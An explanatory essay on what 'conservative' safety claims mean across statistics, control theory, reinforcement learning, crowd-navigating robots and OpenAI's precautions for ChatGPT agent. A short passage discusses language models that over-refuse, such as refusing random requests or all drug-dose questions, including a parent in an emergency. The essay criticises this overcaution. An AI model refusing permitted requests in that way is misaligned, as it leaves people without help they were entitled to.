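Suppose the warehouse managers tell the robot to stay at least two metres from any shelf when moving at full speed, because that feels like a safe distance. They also keep the old hand-written program, which has run for years without hurting anyone, although a newer one might deliver more. The first choice is a safety margin, and the second is a preference for proven designs. Both may be sensible, but neither sets a limit on how often something goes wrong.

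A calculation can turn either choice into a technical claim. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second each second, it stops within 1 metre. A gap longer than that rules out hitting a fixed shelf, if the robot brakes in time and the brakes perform as stated. Similarly, the program's 3,000 days without an injury put the daily risk below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, if the days are independent and alike. That bound still allows about a 30 per cent chance of an injury in the next year.

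AI developers also take precautions of this kind. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites and run programs. The company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, classifies a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold. OpenAI treated it as High anyway and activated the safeguards for that level.

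The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions that mainly required searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert on correcting faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so a series of small improvements could cross it. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for a later model, gpt-5-thinking.

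### Exact uses in statistics and control theory

Outside reinforcement learning, "conservative" sometimes has a precise meaning. Statisticians call a 95 per cent confidence interval conservative if it contains the true value more than 95 per cent of the time over repeated samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion, such as a failure rate, guarantees at least the stated coverage. The upper end of a 95 per cent interval is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed drops to 2.5 per cent. With no failures in 10 trials, the upper end is 31 per cent.

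Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this interval wastefully conservative unless strict coverage is essential. For small samples they recommend shorter intervals, including the Jeffreys interval, which ends at 22 per cent in this example. But the Jeffreys interval does not guarantee strict coverage. If the true failure rate is 25 per cent, the Clopper–Pearson interval from 10 trials contains it 98 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the Jeffreys interval.

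Designers can calculate how much longer the guarantee makes a confidence interval and how many extra trials would offset that. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for both. With 100 trials and a rate near one half, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about one percentage point longer than the Jeffreys interval, and about ten more trials would make up the difference.

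Control theorists use the word "conservative" just as strictly when they calculate which states a system can reach. The exact set is often too hard to compute, so they use an over-approximation, a larger set that contains it. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) explains why this is acceptable for safety. The larger set may include bad states the system can't reach, so the analysis may wrongly classify a safe system as unsafe, but it will not classify an unsafe system as safe. This assumes the model allows everything the real system can do.

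Whether it is more cautious to over-approximate or under-approximate a set of states depends on what the designers want to know. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) recommends over-approximating the states that might lead to an obstacle but under-approximating those certain to lead to a goal. The warehouse robot should avoid any state from which some possible control input leads to a collision. But if it needs to recharge, it should count on reaching the dock only from states where every possible input gets it there.

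*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an over-approximation to bound the probability that the system is in an unsafe region. It multiplies an upper limit on the probability density by an upper limit on the size of the unsafe region that the system might reach. If the density is at most 0.05 per square metre and the region covers at most 0.4 square metres, the probability is at most 2 per cent. This bound holds only if the noise stays within known limits.

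### Four questions

The following test is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard. A claim of conservatism is technical if its author can answer four questions.

1. Which quantity does the method bound?
2. In which direction, and relative to what?
3. With what probability, and under which assumptions?
4. What observation would show the claim to be false?

Three methods that pass are examples of good answers. The third is Conservative UCB, an exploration algorithm that keeps its revenue close to a baseline's.

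| Method | What it bounds, and in which direction | Probability and assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson interval | Coverage of the true rate is at least 95% | Independent trials with one fixed rate | Coverage below 95% at some true rate |
| Over-approximation of unsafe states | The set includes every state that can lead to a collision | Certain, if the model covers the real system | A collision that starts outside the set |
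| Conservative UCB | Expected total reward is at least 90% of the baseline's in every round | Probability $1-\delta$, if each option's average reward stays fixed | Totals below the floor in more than a share $\delta$ of simulated runs |

The second question matters because the same assumption can be cautious for one purpose and unsafe for another. Suppose people in the warehouse walk at between 0.8 and 1.6 metres per second. If someone is walking towards the robot's path, the robot should assume the higher speed. But if someone has to walk 3 metres to get out of its way, they will take 1.9 seconds at the higher speed and 3.75 seconds at the lower. A robot that assumes the higher speed and arrives after 3 seconds could hit a slow walker.

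A claim can also fail on the fourth question because its bound is too loose. For example, constrained policy optimization's limit on excess cost can be higher than the cost of the worst possible policy. When it is, no observation could contradict the limit, so the claim fails the test even though it has been proved.

### Settings that people call conservative

The learning rate is the number that multiplies each gradient to give the change in a network's parameters. A small learning rate, often called conservative, keeps that change small if the gradient is not too large, but a small change in the parameters can still have a large effect on behaviour. For example, if the robot takes the shortcut with probability $1/(1+e^{-1000w})$, raising the parameter $w$ from −0.003 to 0.003 raises that probability from 5 to 95 per cent.

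A small learning rate could pass the test if designers also capped the length of the gradient and proved a limit on how much a parameter change can shift the action probabilities. Without such a proof, calling the learning rate "conservative" only means that training is slow. Suppose the cap is 1 and the proof shows that a parameter change of length $x$ shifts the action probabilities in any state by at most $10x$ in total variation. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one step then shifts them by at most 0.0001, and 100 steps by at most 0.01. Measuring a larger shift would refute the claim.

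Proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a tuned clip is a closer case because its clipping range resembles a limit on the policy, but clipping does not keep the probability ratios within that range, and designers usually choose the range because it gives good scores. They can make a narrower claim if they measure the average KL divergence on the sampled states and reject any update that raises it above 0.02. This bounds the average change in the policy on those states, but not how much reward the policy might lose.

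A conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalty weight chosen by benchmark score also fails, because a good score does not show that the weight is large enough for CQL's lower bound to hold. Designers could test the bound by comparing the policy's predicted value with the reward the policy earns. If the reward is reliably lower than the prediction, the bound does not hold for that policy.

A language model that refuses many requests also looks conservative. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. A model that refuses a random 20 per cent of requests refuses about 20,000 and still answers about 800 of the dangerous ones. Another model refuses only the 1,000 dangerous requests and so answers none of them. The quantity to bound is the share of dangerous requests that get an answer, and the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of it.

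The bound also depends on which requests the developers test. On OpenAI's older test of requests about non-violent illegal activity, ChatGPT agent had a perfect score for avoiding unsafe output. On a harder set that resembles real conversations, it scored 82.6 per cent in the corresponding category. Refusing can also be a mistake. In a test of social bias, OpenAI counted refusals as errors when a question gave enough information to answer it, and most of the agent's errors on those questions were refusals.

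A method with an exact safety claim can let a robot move boldly. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a simulated ground robot that cannot stop and can turn only at a limited rate. The researchers compute the region in which an oncoming obstacle could force a collision. This region extends several metres ahead of the robot and, for a pedestrian, grows with relative speed. Outside it, the robot is free to keep moving. If a collision began outside the region, either the region was wrong or a pedestrian had moved in a way the calculation did not allow.

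In tests with 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians, each covering 100 random scenarios, the CN-CBF method succeeded more often than the alternatives, by a larger margin in denser crowds. Its path lengths and travel times were similar to theirs, so the robot did not become safer by taking long detours or moving slowly. However, the method can relax its safety constraint, and its solution satisfies the original constraint only when it does not do so.

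### The robot that freezes

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a planner can classify every path forward as unsafe once its surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Stopping in a crowd can seem cautious, although a workable path usually exists.

Poor prediction is one possible cause of freezing. If a robot assumes that each person will roughly keep their current speed, its uncertainty about their position grows the further ahead it looks, until the possible positions fill the room. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better prediction cannot solve the problem in general, because the robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will go.

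Suppose three people walk side by side down an aisle 3 metres wide. Each takes up half a metre, and the gaps between them and on either side are equal. Every gap is about 38 centimetres wide, so a robot 60 centimetres wide cannot get through. But the gaps add up to 1.5 metres, and the robot would fit if the people moved over slightly, as people usually do. The planner does not find this option because it treats their paths as fixed.

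The argument for large crowds is similar. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total penalty for length and collisions. More people on the same floor leave less free space, so the lowest penalty rises. Uncertainty about where people will move raises it further by enlarging the area each person might occupy, but removing that uncertainty does not add floor space, so better predictions only raise the crowd density at which the robot freezes.

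We cannot tell from watching a robot freeze which kind of conservatism caused it. The robot might have a rule that it moves only if the probability of a collision, calculated on the assumption that people ignore it, is below 1 per cent. That rule passes the test, at least on paper. Another robot might stop in the same place because its designer made the penalty for approaching people very large. To distinguish the two, we need to know the rule and its assumptions.

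Even the exact rule may not make the robot safe. People do respond to robots, so the rule can overestimate the danger of moving forward. It can also push the robot into evasive manoeuvres that are themselves dangerous. In one of Trautman's runs in a university cafeteria, a robot hit the wall while trying to make room for people. The tracks show that those people were passing between one another.

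Trautman's remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. His model starts with separate predictions for everyone and multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment. The factor is

$$1-\alpha\,e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same spot, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at three times that distance. The likeliest combinations are therefore those in which people and robot make room for each other.

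If a person does not make room, new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), he warns that modelling people and robots independently can make a planner either overcautious or overaggressive.

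The cafeteria experiment covered 488 runs during busy periods. The planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. That version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control at densities of nearly one person per square metre. These results come from one cafeteria, where overhead cameras tracked the crowd, so they may not apply to robots that rely on their own sensors. They show that a less cautious robot can be safer, even though the cooperative model offers no bound on collisions.

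The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained with reinforcement learning still often stop or move too cautiously in crowds. Some researchers predict where the robot is likely to freeze or block people and steer it away in advance. Others change the reward to encourage the robot to keep moving or to discourage unsafe speeds.

An extreme example of conservatism is the planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which had no collisions in 300 simulated trials. If the trials were independent, its collision rate in that mix of crowds is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 7 to 59 per cent as the crowds became denser. The paper distinguishes these timeouts from classical freezing because collision-free paths still existed, but the planner's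 costs favoured waiting.

*EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot that gives up its margin instead. With 10 people in a simulated factory, it stayed about a metre away from them and had no collisions. As the crowd grew, it accepted smaller gaps so that it could keep moving, and with 50 people it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Even then, the factory had only 0.04 people per square metre, about a twenty-fifth of the density in the busiest cafeteria runs, so average density is evidently a poor guide to difficulty across different layouts. Even so, *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report a controlled density, which makes them hard to compare.

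### What caution can do without a bound

A safety margin can protect against hazards left out of a calculation. The warehouse robot's stopping distance of 1 metre was calculated for normal brakes on a dry floor. If a spill reduces its braking to 1.2 metres per second every second, the robot needs 1.67 metres. A robot that relies on the calculated distance hits the shelf, while one that keeps the managers' rough two-metre gap stops in time. The managers didn't have to think of spills to get this protection, but they also couldn't know that two metres would be enough.

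Caution also determines which bounds people look for. Someone has to decide that collisions matter and separate them from the reward before the theory can bound their expected number. Someone also has to decide whether 95 per cent confidence is enough or the harm is serious enough to require 99.9 per cent.

OpenAI's High designation is a cautious practice, but it does not set a bound, such as a maximum probability that a novice could use the model to cause severe harm. Acting before the evidence is definitive can still make sense, and later evidence that the model was harmless would not show that the precaution was unreasonable. If missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as using unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent, assuming they would prevent the harm.

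Waiting for definitive evidence is also a problem when models improve in small steps. Suppose each release gains 3 points on a dangerous-capability test that can't reliably detect differences of less than 5. Comparing each release with the previous one would never show a clear change, although five releases together add 15 points. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological risks, praises OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence and presents it as an example for other developers.

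The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has been careful enough. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the launch, objects that OpenAI did not say whether it claimed to have the security controls required at the High level. The review adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

Individual precautions are easier to check. OpenAI trained the agent to ask its user before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests, it asked in 91 per cent of the relevant cases, and in at least 99.9 per cent of the most critical ones. OpenAI also tested it on eight tasks with a high risk of leaking private data. The agent passed them all, but even if the tasks were a random sample, the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate would extend up to 37 per cent.

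OpenAI acknowledges that the confidence intervals for its capability tests have a related weakness. The intervals reflect how much a model's results vary when it attempts the same problems again, but not all the variation between problems. They can therefore be too narrow, especially when a model succeeds or fails almost every time. This means they may be the opposite of conservative in the statistical sense, even though the decision they informed was cautious.

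Caution about one harm can also increase another. The two-metre gap keeps the robot away from shelves, but in a narrow aisle it may force the robot into the middle, where people walk. A model that refuses all questions about drug doses will not help anyone overdose, but will also refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. The designers may have counted only the first harm in each case, and calling the design conservative makes the second easier to overlook.

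### From a cautious phrase to a theorem

"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" shows how easily a phrase can move between the two senses. In the introduction, Bharadhwaj and colleagues compare their goal with the way people and animals learn to act cautiously after failures, and they say they want an agent that errs on the side of caution in dangerous settings. That phrase describes how the agent should behave, but it does not yet place a bound on any quantity.

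When they explain the method, they call an estimate conservative if it exceeds the true probability of failure, which is meant to let the agent "err on the side of caution while exploring". Calling an estimate conservative in this sense is a technical claim, since researchers can compare the estimate with the actual failure rate. But high estimates do not guarantee cautious behaviour. Suppose an agent can take either the aisle, with a true risk of 1 per cent, or the shortcut, with a true risk of 10 per cent, and the critic estimates the risks at 18 and 12 per cent. Both estimates are too high, yet an agent that chooses the lower one takes the more dangerous route.

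Two results then bound the new policy's probability of failure. Lemma 1 bounds the *predicted* probability, calculated from the states the old policy visited, by $\chi+\zeta-\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a chosen limit $\chi$ of 0.03, a sampling error $\zeta$ of 0.01, an average overestimate $\Delta$ of 0.0002 and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 2 per cent. Theorem 1 adds the term for the change in state visits to bound the *actual* probability.

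Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the result as a small number that depends on $\chi$. That description fits the lemma, but the extra term in the theorem can push its bound far above 1, and the bound then gives no numerical support for the phrase "err on the side of caution".

Their wording moves further from the mathematics after the theorem on total failures, where they conclude that training will converge to a policy with no failures. But the theorem's bound on the total keeps growing, so failures can continue indefinitely even though the average failure rate must fall towards zero. They are more careful in their discussion of limitations, where they explain that their theory bounds the probability of failure but does not reduce the number of failures to zero.
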